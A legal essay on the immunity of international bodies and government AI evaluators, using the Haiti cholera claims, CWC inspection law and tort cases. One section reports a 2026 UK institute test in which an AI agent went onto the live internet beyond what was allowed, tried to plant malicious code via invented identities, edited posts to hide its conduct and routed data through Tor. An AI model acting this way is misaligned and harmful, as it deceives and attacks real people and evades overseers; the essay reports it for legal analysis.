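Cholera broke out in Haiti in October 2010. Victims who later sued said the UN had brought in peacekeepers from Nepal, where the disease was common, without screening them. They also said the UN had housed the peacekeepers in a base that let raw sewage reach a tributary of the Artibonite, the river that tens of thousands of people relied on for water. A UN-appointed panel of experts reported in 2011 that a South Asian strain had contaminated the river, but that no group or individual was at fault. Two years later the same experts wrote that people at the UN base were the most likely source.

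The United Nations' *A new approach to cholera in Haiti* (2016) reports 794,630 suspected cases and 9,307 deaths by October 2016. Human Rights Watch's *Haiti Cholera Resurgence Threatens Vulnerable Communities* (2025) gives later figures of more than 820,000 infections and about 9,800 deaths.

Section 29 of the 1946 Convention requires the UN to offer another way of settling private-law disputes, and a claim that somebody negligently polluted a river looks like one. In November 2011 lawyers for about 5,000 victims asked the UN for compensation. The UN replied fifteen months later that it could not receive the claims because considering them would involve a review of political and policy matters. In effect, the UN decided for itself that section 29 did not apply, and the victims had nowhere to appeal.

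They went to court in New York instead. The UN did not appear, and the US government argued for its immunity. The victims mainly argued that the UN's immunity depended on its complying with section 29, so it could not refuse to settle their claims and still be immune from suit. In *Georges v. United Nations* (2016), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected this for two reasons. First, the Convention gives the UN immunity "except insofar as in any particular case it has expressly waived" it, and naming one exception implies that there are no others. Second, a treaty, like a contract, makes one promise conditional on another only if it uses plain words such as "if" or "provided that", which the Convention does not use here.

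This reading of the text is convincing, but it leaves the victims unable to enforce the duty in section 29. The judges also held that individuals could not rely on the UN's alleged breach of the treaty, since that was a matter for the states that had signed it. Haiti could have tried to get the dispute before the International Court of Justice, as happened with Malaysia, but it never did. A poor country that depends on the UN for aid and security is badly placed to challenge it in this way.

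The day after the ruling, Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, announced a new approach, under which the UN accepted moral but not legal responsibility to the victims. He asked member states for about $400 million in voluntary contributions over two years, part of it to fight the disease and part to help the people it had hurt most. UNDP's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026) shows that the fund set up for this purpose had received $21.9 million from donors by the end of 2025, with nothing received that year, and had 56 cents left. The total included $10 million from the American aid agency and $5,237 from Nepal.

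That comes to about $28 for each suspected case up to October 2016, and the victims did not receive it in cash. The fund paid UN agencies, which spent the money on emergency health work and community projects. The UN Haiti Cholera Response MPTF's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) says that the projects had reached 43 communities, with water points, latrines, a restored youth centre and a solar-powered mill. The projects were useful, but a widow in a village without one got nothing. UN News reported a statement by a group of independent human rights experts, who said that the UN had "failed to pay any compensation".

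### Claims commissions and the cap on payments

The UN's standard agreement with a country that hosts peacekeepers provides for a standing claims commission, with one member from each side and a jointly chosen chair. The agreements for Bosnia and Haiti both included this clause, but the UN has never set up such a commission anywhere. Most claims go to local review boards made up of the mission's own staff, which deal with traffic accidents and damaged property. The boards pay compensation, but a claimant who thinks an award is too low has no independent body to complain to.

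UN General Assembly resolution 52/247, adopted in 1998, limits compensation claims by people harmed by peacekeeping operations. They normally have six months to claim, from the injury or its discovery. The UN pays for economic loss, such as medical bills and lost earnings, but not for pain or grief. It pays at most $50,000 for any one person's injury, illness or death, and uses local standards of compensation to set the actual sum. It pays nothing for damage that its forces cause out of "operational necessity", meaning steps they had to take to carry out their mandate.

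A cap makes costs predictable, which may persuade states to pay for a mission at all. Even under this modest cap, paying the maximum for each of the 9,307 deaths the UN counted in Haiti, and nothing to the survivors, would have cost $465 million, about 21 times what donors gave. Actual awards would have been much lower because Haitian earnings are low, but they would have gone to the bereaved families.

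Under a similar limit in an AI treaty, a cyclist with a broken arm might get most of what a court would award, while a company that lost a month's trade as it restored its files might get only the cost of the repairs. Six months to claim is also short for someone who has to work out that an unexplained intrusion came from an inspector's test, though it would help that the time runs from discovery.

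The UN has paid outsiders larger sums when a government pressed their claims. In 1965 it agreed to pay Belgium $1.5 million for harm that UN forces had done to Belgians in the Congo. Belgium had far more diplomats, money and influence than Haiti. Victims of an AI test would also depend on their government's influence. An American company could expect the State Department's help, while a clinic in a small country might wait for years.

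### Complaint panels and the World Bank's lending arm

Other international bodies let people complain to a panel. The World Bank created its Inspection Panel in 1993 for people who believe a project the bank finances has harmed them. The panel investigates whether the bank followed its own policies and reports to the bank's board. It cannot award compensation or stop a project, but embarrassing findings can influence the bank's decisions. The bank withdrew from the Arun III dam in Nepal in 1995, after the panel's first case.

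The limits of this method became clear in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2019. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's arm for lending to private companies, had lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. Farmers and fishermen nearby said that the plant had polluted their air and water and ruined their catch. In 2013, the IFC's own ombudsman found that the IFC had not supervised the project properly, but the IFC's management disputed much of the report. The ombudsman was the only body that would hear the villagers' complaint, and the finding brought them no remedy.

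They sued in Washington, where the IFC has its headquarters. A 1945 American law gives international organisations the same immunity as foreign governments. At the time that meant nearly complete immunity, but Congress has since allowed suits against foreign governments over their commercial activities, among other things. The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to one, that the organisations' immunity had narrowed in the same way.

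The villagers still lost. The exception for commercial activity applied only if the core of their case was something the IFC had done in the United States. The lower courts decided that the core was how the plant was built and run in India. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the villagers in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again.

*Jam* makes little difference to the UN, because the 1946 Convention grants it full immunity regardless of the general American rule. But it could matter a great deal to an AI inspectorate whose founding treaty had no provision on immunity. If the US president put such an agency under the 1945 law, people could sue it in the United States in the cases where they can sue a foreign government. The International Superintelligence Agency in Yudkowsky and Soares's draft would be in roughly this position unless a later agreement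 gave it more immunity.

### Waiver and prosecution at home

A waiver makes every other substitute unnecessary, but the organisation decides whether to grant one. ESA's council refused one to Waite and Kennedy, and the UN refused one to Haitian cholera victims. A second group of cholera victims argued that the UN had already waived its immunity in the 1990s, when it accepted in general terms that it must pay for harm done by peacekeepers. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York rejected that argument in *LaVenture et al v. United Nations et al*, because a general promise to pay is not an express waiver in a particular case.

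The UN has been much more willing to waive immunity for corrupt employees. In 2005 Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, waived the immunity of Alexander Yakovlev, a purchasing officer who then pleaded guilty in New York to charges that included taking bribes from UN contractors. Another purchasing officer, Sanjaya Bahel, lost his immunity and was convicted in 2007. The UN has less reason to protect a corrupt employee, who has cheated it as well and whose trial costs it little, whereas a suit by cholera victims could have cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. An AI inspectorate would probably waive immunity for an employee who took a bribe but hesitate to waive it if a test escaped containment and harmed people.

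If there is no waiver, the official's own country can prosecute. General Assembly resolution 62/63, adopted in 2007, urges states to ensure they can try their nationals for serious crimes committed while working for the UN abroad. The UN refers credible allegations to the official's government and reports on them every year. But the resolution cannot compel a government to act. Many governments have told the UN little or nothing about how they handled referrals, and few referred cases are known to have led to convictions.

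The ordinary reasons for this are that the witnesses and evidence are in another country, the crime may not be one that the home state's courts can try, and few prosecutors at home will make it a priority. AI adds a worse reason, because if a Chinese inspector passed an American developer's secrets to a Chinese company, or an American inspector did the reverse, the government with the power to prosecute might be the one that had asked for the secrets.

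### The American answer for chemical inspections

When the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress worried that foreign inspectors would steal American companies' secrets and that nobody would compensate the companies. In 1998 it passed a law making the United States itself liable for the inspectors' actions (22 U.S.C. § 6713).

A company that loses property because of an inspector's actions can claim compensation from the US government, as if the government had taken the property for public use. The section also lets people sue in the federal district courts over "any tort" (a civil wrong such as negligence) that an inspector commits in the course of the work. The government cannot claim its own immunity in either kind of case. The inspector stays immune, but the victim can sue the government, which is able to pay, in an ordinary court.

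Congress then tried to get the money back by letting the attorney general sue a foreign state that refuses to reimburse the United States for payments it made because of an inspector who acted at that state's direction. An American company can sue a foreign company that received its secrets. If a court holds the United States liable, the inspector responsible faces at least ten years of sanctions, including a ban on loans from American banks and a freeze on assets in the United States. A foreign government that knowingly helped with a leak faces at least five years of sanctions, though the president can waive those for national security.

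The sanctions on inspectors are the weakest part of the law. An inspector's "actions or omissions" are enough to trigger them, so they could fall on someone who was only careless and was not a party to the case. The separate visa ban is narrower because it requires a wilful leak, but it also covers the inspector's spouse and minor children. An inspector who could lose a mortgage over a mistake is less independent than the treaty intends. An AI law could keep the compensation and limit the sanctions to deliberate leaks.

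Nobody seems to have won a published judgment under section 6713 in the 28 years since Congress passed it. That may be because the inspectors have not disclosed American secrets, or because the United States restricts what they can take away, for example by barring them from sending samples to laboratories abroad. No court has shown how the section would work in practice, so the example below follows its wording.

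### A developer loses a training method

Suppose an AI treaty gave its inspectors the same immunity as chemical inspectors, and Congress copied section 6713 for the treaty. In January an inspector visits a developer in San Francisco, writes down the details of a new training method, and carelessly leaves the notes where others can read them. In May a foreign rival releases a model that appears to use the same method.

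1. The developer notifies the US authority responsible for the treaty, which under the chemical weapons law is the State Department. It must then wait a year before its claim can go ahead, while the department seeks redress from the inspectorate and the governments involved.
2. After that the developer takes its claim to the Court of Federal Claims in Washington. It has to produce enough evidence that, if nobody answered it, the court could find that an inspector's acts or omissions had let the secret out without authorisation. It might use its own logs of what the inspector opened, and some odd detail that turns up in both models. It does not have to prove that the inspector was careless.
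3. The US government must then disprove the claim. This is an unusual position, since Justice Department lawyers might have to argue that a Chinese inspector had kept an American company's secrets.
4. If the government fails, the Treasury pays. The government can then try to recover the money abroad.

Shifting the burden of proof to the government helps the developer because neither side can compel the best evidence. The inspector's notes are inviolable, and the inspector cannot be made to testify. In an ordinary lawsuit, the missing evidence would weaken the developer's case, but here it weakens the government's. The inspectorate could hand over the notes voluntarily, and the government has more influence than any company over that decision.

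Valuing the secret is harder. If the rival caught up after four months, and both sides agree that the method earned the developer an extra $20 million for every month no rival had it, the loss still depends on how long the rival would have needed without the leak.

| Time the rival would have needed without the leak | Months of advantage lost | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8 | $160 million |
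| 6 months | 2 | $40 million |
| 4 months | 0 | Nothing |

Nobody can observe what the rival would have done, so each side would hire experts to estimate it. The U.S. Code requires the court to consider, among other things, whether the technology emerged elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. This evidence could help either side. A rival that has the method in May may have got it from the notes, but it may also have been close to finding it alone, in which case the secret was worth little in January. AI researchers often reach similar ideas within months of each other, so how soon the rival would have found the method alone would probably be the main dispute in most cases.

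Even the $20 million is generous to the developer. Courts usually base compensation for property on its market value on the day of the loss, and companies rarely sell a training method on its own. To prove the method's value, the developer would also have to explain the secret in detail to the court and the government's experts. The judge can seal the records, but more people would still know the secret.

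Despite these problems, the developer would be better off than if it could sue the inspector in California. There it would face the same argument about value and get less help with proof, and few inspectors could pay $160 million.

### Which harms the substitutes can cover

A cyclist injured by an inspector needs money, from whatever source. American law already lets people injured by a diplomat sue the diplomat's insurer directly, and an AI treaty could require inspectors to carry insurance that victims can claim against in the same way. For medical bills, this would be an almost complete substitute for suing the inspector in a local court. It would not punish an inspector who drove drunk. The realistic options for that are a waiver of immunity or a trial in the inspector's own country, and the trial might never happen because UN General Assembly resolution 62/63 is aimed at serious crimes.

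Compensation from the host state would help a developer whose trade secret was leaked more than a local court would, if that state offers it. A Chinese developer would need a Chinese version of section 6713 and courts willing to rule against the government. Compensation would also not cover any secret that the Director-General of Yudkowsky and Soares's agency chose to publish, because the section's test for stolen information requires unauthorised disclosure.

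A false but honest finding is different. A good substitute for a lawsuit would pay the developer little or nothing, because immunity is supposed to remove the threat of large damages. The developer mostly needs a quick correction, and a complaint panel with technical staff could re-examine the evidence in weeks, while a defamation suit might take years. The panel would need the power to publish its conclusion even if the inspectorate disagreed, or it would end up like the IFC's ombudsman. Congress would also have to be careful about copying the words "any tort" from section 6713, which seem wide enough to include defamation. American taxpayers might then have to pay a developer for an inspector's criticism of it.

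The UN's record on waiving immunity in bribery cases is fairly encouraging, and a local criminal court could try the inspector once immunity was waived. People harmed by the model the inspector corruptly cleared could sue the developer that paid the bribe. This recourse would fail if the inspector's own government were behind the bribe and also had a say in the waiver. Governments would have that say under the American and Chinese plan for inspecting each other's labs.

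The substitutes are weakest for an escaped test, the case most like Haiti. There could be many victims in many countries, the cause would be open to dispute, and the total claims could exceed the inspectorate's budget. An organisation in that position has strong reason to call the claims political and refuse them. A law like section 6713 would help people who could sue in the United States, but it is unclear how far an American court would go in making American taxpayers pay for a crashed hospital network in Brazil.

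Space law handles a similar problem better. A 1972 treaty requires a state that launches an object into space to pay for any damage the object does on the ground, regardless of fault. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981. States could accept the same duty for tests that their inspectorate runs, and pay into a fund before the first test instead of asking for donations after an accident. Victims would still need their own government to bring the claim, but they would not have to prove carelessness by an agency whose papers no court can obtain.

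## Government evaluators in their own courts and in foreign ones

A compensation fund of that kind would take years to negotiate. Governments already test AI models with their own employees, whom no treaty protects and who depend on ordinary national law. That law protects them quite well in the United States and Europe but leaves some victims with nobody to sue.

### How the United States replaces its employees in court

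People who sue a careless federal employee usually end up suing the United States. Under the Westfall Act of 1988, the attorney general can certify that the employee was doing their job at the time. The United States then replaces the employee as defendant, and a case begun in state court moves to federal court. A judge may review the certification. The Act does not protect employees who violate the Constitution, and it does not cover contractors, so a private firm that ran tests for CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI centre, would normally have to defend itself.

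The claim against the government then follows the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which makes the United States liable roughly as a private employer would be. A judge hears the case without a jury and cannot award punitive damages. The 1946 Act also has exceptions that can leave a victim with no one to sue. In *United States v. Smith* (1991), a baby had suffered brain damage at birth in an American army hospital in Italy. The family could not sue the doctor, whom the Westfall Act protected, or the government, because the 1946 Act excludes claims that arise abroad. The Supreme Court later held that a claim arises where the injury happens. If a CAISI test escaped and crashed a hospital network in Brazil, the hospital would have no claim under the 1946 Act, even if the staff had made every mistake in the United States.

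Regulators rely most on the exception for "discretionary functions", meaning choices that the law leaves to officials. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a baby who caught polio from an oral vaccine said that one agency had licensed the vaccine without receiving required test data, and that another had released the batch although it did not meet safety standards. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case proceed. It held that the exception applies only if the employee had a choice to make and the choice was of a kind that involves social, economic or political policy. The exception therefore does not protect an employee who ignores a rule that orders a specific action.

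The clinic that lost patient records to a faulty model could apply this test to CAISSI. If a regulation required twelve tests before the centre cleared a model, and an employee ran only eight, the clinic would have a fair chance of overcoming the exception. If the regulation required only "appropriate testing", the clinic would probably lose. An agency can therefore reduce its exposure by keeping its rules vague, which is a bad incentive for a safety body. The clinic would also have trouble if it had bought the model because CAISSI published a favourable report. The Act excludes claims for misrepresentation, and in 1961 the Supreme Court applied that exclusion to a couple who had overpaid for a house after relying on a careless federal valuation.

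*United States v. Gaubert* (1991) widened the exception. Federal regulators had helped run a troubled Texas savings bank, advising on its daily business and arranging new managers. Thomas Gaubert, its largest shareholder, blamed them for its collapse and claimed $100 million. The Supreme Court rejected his argument that policy choices are made only at the top and not in the daily running of a bank. If the rules leave a decision to an official at any level, judges presume that the official based it on policy. The Court said the exception does not cover an official who drives carelessly on government business, because choices made at the wheel have nothing to do with regulatory policy. A cyclist hit by a CAISI evaluator driving carelessly on an official errand could therefore recover damages from the United States.

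A developer has a better claim over a leak than over a false finding. The Act bars suits for libel, slander and misrepresentation, so a company could not recover for a mistaken report. But in *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2005), the federal appeals court in Washington let a drug company's claim go ahead after the Food and Drug Administration posted the company's manufacturing secrets on a public website. The court reasoned that a criminal statute forbids federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authority and so leaves them no discretion.

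### Bad faith and the Bank of England

English law protects two financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, and their staff from liability in damages for what they do in their official functions, unless they acted in bad faith or breached human rights law.

Savers who lose money when a bank fails must therefore prove something worse than carelessness, and can sue for misfeasance in public office. The House of Lords defined this tort in *Three Rivers District Council v. Bank of England* (2000), which thousands of depositors brought after the Bank of Credit and Commerce International collapsed in 1991. The claimant must show either that an official meant to cause injury, or that the official knew the act was unlawful and would probably injure people like the claimant, or was recklessly indifferent to both. An honest official who badly misjudges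 a bank has not committed this tort.

The depositors' case went to trial in 2004, and the liquidators abandoned it in November 2005 after 256 days in court. The Bank of England won completely, but it had spent twelve years defending itself. Good-faith protection does little to stop a determined claimant from starting a case, because an allegation of bad faith is enough for the case to proceed despite the statute.

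AISI lacks even this protection. It is part of a ministry and no statute gives it special rules, so under the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 people can sue the government for negligence by AISI's staff much as they could sue a company. Ordinary negligence law would still defeat many claims. In 1987 the Privy Council, then Hong Kong's highest court, held that the territory's commissioner of deposit-taking companies owed no duty of care to people who had lost savings in a company he had registered. A British clinic that lost money because AISI overlooked a flaw in a model would face much the same objection. A hospital would have a stronger case if an AISI test damaged its computers, since AISI would have caused the harm itself.

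### EU officials and the experts they hire

The EU's Protocol No 7 gives European Union officials functional immunity, which covers what they say and write in an official capacity and continues after they leave. Their institution must waive it whenever doing so would not harm the Union's interests. The Court of Justice has read the immunity narrowly. In *Sayag v. Leduc* (1968), an engineer from Euratom, the European atomic agency, had an accident while driving visitors to a nuclear site in his own car. The Court held that driving a car is an official act only in unusual cases.

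Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the Union to compensate for damage its institutions or servants cause in performing their duties, and only the Union's own courts can hear such claims. The claimant must show a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect individuals, and a direct link between the breach and the loss. Where officials had wide discretion, "serious" means that they plainly and gravely exceeded the limits of that discretion.

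That test is hard to meet. The electrical company Schneider claimed about €1.7 billion after the Commission wrongly blocked its merger with a competitor in 2001. The Court of Justice agreed that the Commission had seriously breached Schneider's right to defend itself, but allowed compensation only for the cost of taking part in a second review, which came to €50,000. A frontier developer that lost a product launch because of a mistaken finding by the AI Office could face a similar dispute over how much of the loss the mistake caused.

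Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf. The Act binds them to secrecy but does not mention immunity. The protocol's main clause protects "officials and other servants", and the Council regulation that lists those servants covers people with EU staff contracts, so an outside expert with a contract for services is probably not included. Another clause protects members of the Union's "advisory bodies". An expert from the AI Act's scientific panel might try to rely on it, but the treaties use that phrase for two large committees that represent regions and social groups.

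The experts can therefore probably be sued personally. A developer that blamed an expert for a leak could try to sue the Union, since the expert acted for the Commission, and could also sue the expert in the expert's home courts, where the protocol would offer no defence. An evaluator considering an appointment would do well to ask for an indemnity in the contract, which the Commission could offer without any change to the law.

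### Does protection make regulators timid or lax?

The standard case for protection comes from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors that sets international standards. Its Core Principle 2 treats legal protection as part of a supervisor's independence. Under it, laws should protect supervisors and their staff from lawsuits over what they do, or fail to do, in good faith, and from the cost of defending themselves. Protection from legal costs matters because few employees could afford to defend a case like *Three Rivers*, even if they won.

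The argument for protecting supervisors is that they will otherwise choose whatever is least likely to get them sued. If both developers and people harmed by a missed danger could sue AI evaluators, most of the pressure would come from developers, who would sue more often. A developer knows who published a damaging finding and can estimate its loss within days, while the injured people may never learn that anybody examined the model.

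Critics reply that protected supervisors take less care. Fear for their jobs and reputations can offset some of this, but mostly when failures become public, and much AI evaluation is confidential. The argument that fear of lawsuits makes supervisors timid is also weaker than its supporters claim, because the usual protection removes a reason to hold back without adding a reason to act. It covers inaction as well as action, so a supervisor who ignores a dangerous bank is as safe from a lawsuit as one who closes it.

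Empirical research has not settled the matter. Ashraf Khan's *Legal Protection* (2018), an International Monetary Fund working paper, compares the legal protection that countries give supervisors and argues for it, but a comparison of laws cannot show how supervisors behave. Masciandaro, Pansini and Quintyn (2011) examined about a hundred countries in the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, and found that those with better-rated arrangements for supervisors' independence and accountability fared no better. Their ratings combine legal protection with budgets, appointments and many other factors, so the effect of protection alone remains unknown. The closest evidence on timidity comes from British fire brigades. Hartshorne, Smith and Everton (2000) studied them after courts had begun to hold some liable for negligence, and found little sign that fear of lawsuits had changed how they fought fires.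 Fire crews rarely face companies with legal departments, so the result may not apply to AI evaluators, but it does suggest that legislators should ask for evidence before accepting that liability makes officials timid.

European law lets each country decide whether a supervisor is liable to people harmed by its mistakes. In *Peter Paul v. Germany* (2004), three people who had lost savings when a German bank with no deposit insurance failed sued the state for supervising it badly. Under German law, the supervisor acted only in the public interest, so it owed nothing to individual savers. The Court of Justice found nothing in EU banking law to prevent this, because the directives required states to supervise banks but gave savers no right to compensation for bad supervision. The savers did recover about €20,000 each, but only because Germany had been late in setting up the deposit insurance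 that an EU directive required.

*Peter Paul* makes it harder to sue the AI Office for missing a danger. The claimant would need to show that the AI Act's rules on evaluation exist to protect individuals like them, and the judges declined to read banking rules that way. The case also suggests a better remedy, since the savers were paid from a guarantee that did not require them to prove anybody careless.

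### Suing a foreign government in the United States

A government evaluator who works abroad, or whose test causes damage abroad, has a further defence. The US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 makes foreign states and their agencies immune from suit in American courts unless one of its exceptions applies. Two of these exceptions matter for AI evaluation.

The exception for commercial activity depends on what the state did, not why. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that Argentina had acted commercially when it issued bonds to stabilise its currency, because private companies issue bonds too. A state can lose its immunity under this exception even if it acted only abroad, provided the commercial activity had a direct effect in the United States.

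The other exception lets people sue a foreign state for money over injury, death or property damage in the United States caused by a wrongful act of that state or its employees. Congress was mainly concerned with traffic accidents. It excluded claims based on discretionary functions, in nearly the same words as the 1946 Act, and claims for libel, slander, misrepresentation, deceit and interference with contracts. A developer in San Francisco therefore could not sue Britain under this exception over a false finding by AISI, wherever the evaluator was working.

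In *Samantar v. Yousuf* (2010), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the 1976 Act protects states but not individual officials. Somalis who said that government forces had tortured them and killed their relatives had sued Mohamed Ali Samantar, a former Somali prime minister living in Virginia. Judges decide an official's immunity under older, unwritten rules and give great weight to the State Department's view. Samantar lost his claim to immunity, and the plaintiffs won $21 million. The ruling still gives civil servants some protection, because a court can apply the Act if a suit against an official is really a suit against the state. A British evaluator sued over an ordinary test could probably get the case dismissed on that ground or with a letter from the State Department. Whether the department sent one would depend on relations between the two governments at the time.

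### The UK institute's tests in July 2026

AISI has already had an incident that could have led to such a case. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for AI agents to attack. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

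In the worst sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent people harmful files and left instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub that later agents found and used. The maintainer refused the code. A suspicious member of the public opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. Thubron, in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test*, adds that the agent signed one report in Danish to win over a Danish-speaking maintainer.

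AISI's security team noticed on 28 July that data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They stopped the runs within about an hour. The institute found no resulting real-world harm but acknowledged that some actions had limited effects. It told GitHub and contacted others who were affected.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they did not have to break out of anything to get online. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to see what the models could do at their best. In some runs, staff had misconfigured the instructions, which made the task wrongly appear to the agent to be impossible within its limits. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against real people. AISI wrote that it had accepted this risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered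 quickly enough as models improved.

A later study makes such conduct easier to foresee, so an evaluator who repeated AISI's set-up today could hardly claim to be surprised by it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly.

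### Could a victim in California sue?

No one is known to have suffered a loss, so suppose a programmer in Oakland had opened one of the agent's files and lost client work that cost $80,000 to rebuild. Her best American court would be the federal court in San Francisco, because the damage happened in its district. She would have to get through the following steps, most of which are uncertain.

1. Britain is the defendant. AISI is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so the court would treat it as the state itself. Britain is immune unless the programmer finds an exception. This step is fairly certain.
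2. She could argue that the test was commercial activity, since private firms such as Irregular run the same kind of test for pay. Britain would answer that AISI sells nothing and tests models to protect the public. The public purpose should not matter, but the absence of any trade might. No court seems to have decided the point.
3. If that fails, she needs the exception for wrongful acts. She lost property in California, but AISI's staff made their mistakes in Britain. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), the federal appeals court in Washington refused to hear a claim by a man in Maryland whose computer Ethiopia had allegedly infected with spyware, because the whole wrong had not taken place in the United States. The appeals court that covers California has been more flexible, but the programmer would be asking it to go further than it has before.
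4. Britain would call the decision to allow internet access discretionary. In *Broidy Capital Management v. Qatar* (2020), the appeals court for California applied that exclusion to a hacking campaign that Qatar had allegedly run against an American fundraiser, so it might well apply it to a safety test.
5. Britain could add that her claim rests on deceit, since the agent lied to her. She would reply that she is suing over careless supervision and that no official deceived anyone.

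AISI's candour would both help and hurt her case. When AISI wrote that it had weighed the risk of open internet access and failed to revisit the decision, it came close to admitting carelessness. But judges also regard weighing realism against risk as a policy choice, and the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the technical report describes internet access as a "deliberate part" of the tests. Her best argument would be that the instructions were misconfigured, because a faulty prompt is a plain mistake that no policy explains, much like the example of careless driving in *Gaubert*. She would then have to prove that this mistake caused her loss, but AISI found that some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

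She would probably lose in California. In London she could sue the British government without having to argue about foreign immunity, and damage to her own files would give her a stronger claim than a purely financial loss. She would still have to show that AISI owed a duty of care to a stranger whom its agent chose to attack, a question no English court has decided. The loser usually pays much of the winner's legal costs in England, so even a good claim for $80,000 might not be worth the risk. A letter to the ministry would be a sensible start. She could also sue Anthropic, which has no immunity, but it would say that AISI had switched off Anthropic's filters and run the agent.

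If the real maintainer lives in Denmark, neither American exception is likely to help him, because he was not injured in the United States. English courts have been more willing than American ones to let people in his position sue. In 2024 the Court of Appeal denied Bahrain immunity from a claim by two dissidents in Britain, who alleged that it had infected their laptops with spyware from abroad. Danish courts would not have to follow that ruling.

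AISI's staff also visit developers. The table compares a CAISI official and an AISI official who each commit one of the five acts while working in San Francisco.

| Act | American official | British official |
|---|---|---|
| Injures a cyclist on the way to work | The driver or an insurer pays; the United States pays if it was an official errand | The same, with Britain in place of the United States |
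| Carelessly leaks a trade secret | The developer can probably sue the United States | Uncertain; the court would have to treat the secret as property lost in the United States |
| Publishes a damaging finding that is wrong | No claim for libel or misrepresentation | No claim for libel or misrepresentation |
| Takes a bribe to clear a model | Federal prosecution | Prosecution in Britain, and probably in the United States under a 2023 law on foreign officials who take bribes |
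| Runs a test that escapes | Depends on whether the official broke a specific rule; no claim for damage abroad | As for the Oakland programmer, but with a better chance, because the mistake happened in California |

Both officials have less protection than a chemical weapons inspector, but neither has to fear a defamation suit, the claim most likely to make an evaluator timid.

### 4chan's suit against Ofcom

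Two American websites have tested the immunity of Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator. Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act, which applies to foreign sites with enough British users. 4chan, a forum with few rules, has about 1.4 million, according to Katten's *Dear Ofcom, Your Case Is Legally Void* (2026). In 2025 Ofcom asked 4chan for its assessment of the risk of illegal content and for its worldwide revenue, and that October fined it £20,000 for not supplying them. Curcio (2026), in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*, reports daily penalties that reached £6,000 and a further £520,000 in March 2026, most of it for failing to check users' ages.

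The forums 4chan and Kiwi Farms sued Ofcom in Washington in August 2025. They said its demands violated their constitutional rights, including free speech, and that Ofcom had sent the demands by email instead of through the treaty channels between the US and the UK. To get around Ofcom's immunity, they argued that it was engaged in commerce because it charges fees to the platforms it regulates. Ofcom answered, in Katten's summary, that it was acting as a government, and that nobody could sue the American communications regulator in London over a similar dispute.

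Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026. He held that Ofcom was immune and that demanding information and imposing fines are regulatory acts, which private businesses do not perform. He did not decide whether the demands violated free speech. The forums failed because they used American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield to protect themselves", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US court dismisses 4chan’s case against Britain’s media regulator*. They could raise their objections in the British courts, or in an American court if Ofcom tried to collect the fines in the United States.

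Ofcom would probably fail if it asked an American court to enforce its fines against 4chan, because American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution and need not enforce foreign penalties at all. 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, quotes the judge's remarks at length in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (2026). In October, Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee that if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom would eventually have to accept that it could not recover the money. Byrne calls this an admission of defeat. That may be true of the fines, but he also expects Ofcom to seek wider powers to block foreign sites in Britain, and it does not need an American court to do that.

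The result seems a reasonable compromise for a company like 4chan, which says it has no staff or property abroad. Ofcom can decide what the law requires in Britain, and 4chan can ignore its fines in the United States. The forums complain that they face the threat of growing fines and cannot get an American judge to rule on those fines until Ofcom chooses to collect them. But if American courts heard such suits, every regulated company could sue foreign regulators in its home courts, and other countries would surely let their companies do the same to American agencies.

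Unlike 4chan, frontier AI developers have offices, customers and money in Europe. The AI Office could collect a fine from an American developer without an American court's help, so the legal protection 4chan has would be of little use to the developer. The developer could instead challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel or reduce fines under the AI Act, and a company of that size can afford to bring the case.

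### Bills to let Americans sue foreign regulators

Byrne wants Congress to change the law. During the case, he wrote a model bill, the GRANITE Act (Guaranteeing Rights Against Novel International Tyranny and Extortion). According to *Wyoming's GRANITE Act Hints at Global Speech Battle to Come* (Allaire, 2026), the bill would have removed foreign regulators' immunity for "foreign censorship" and made them pay $10 million for each violation.

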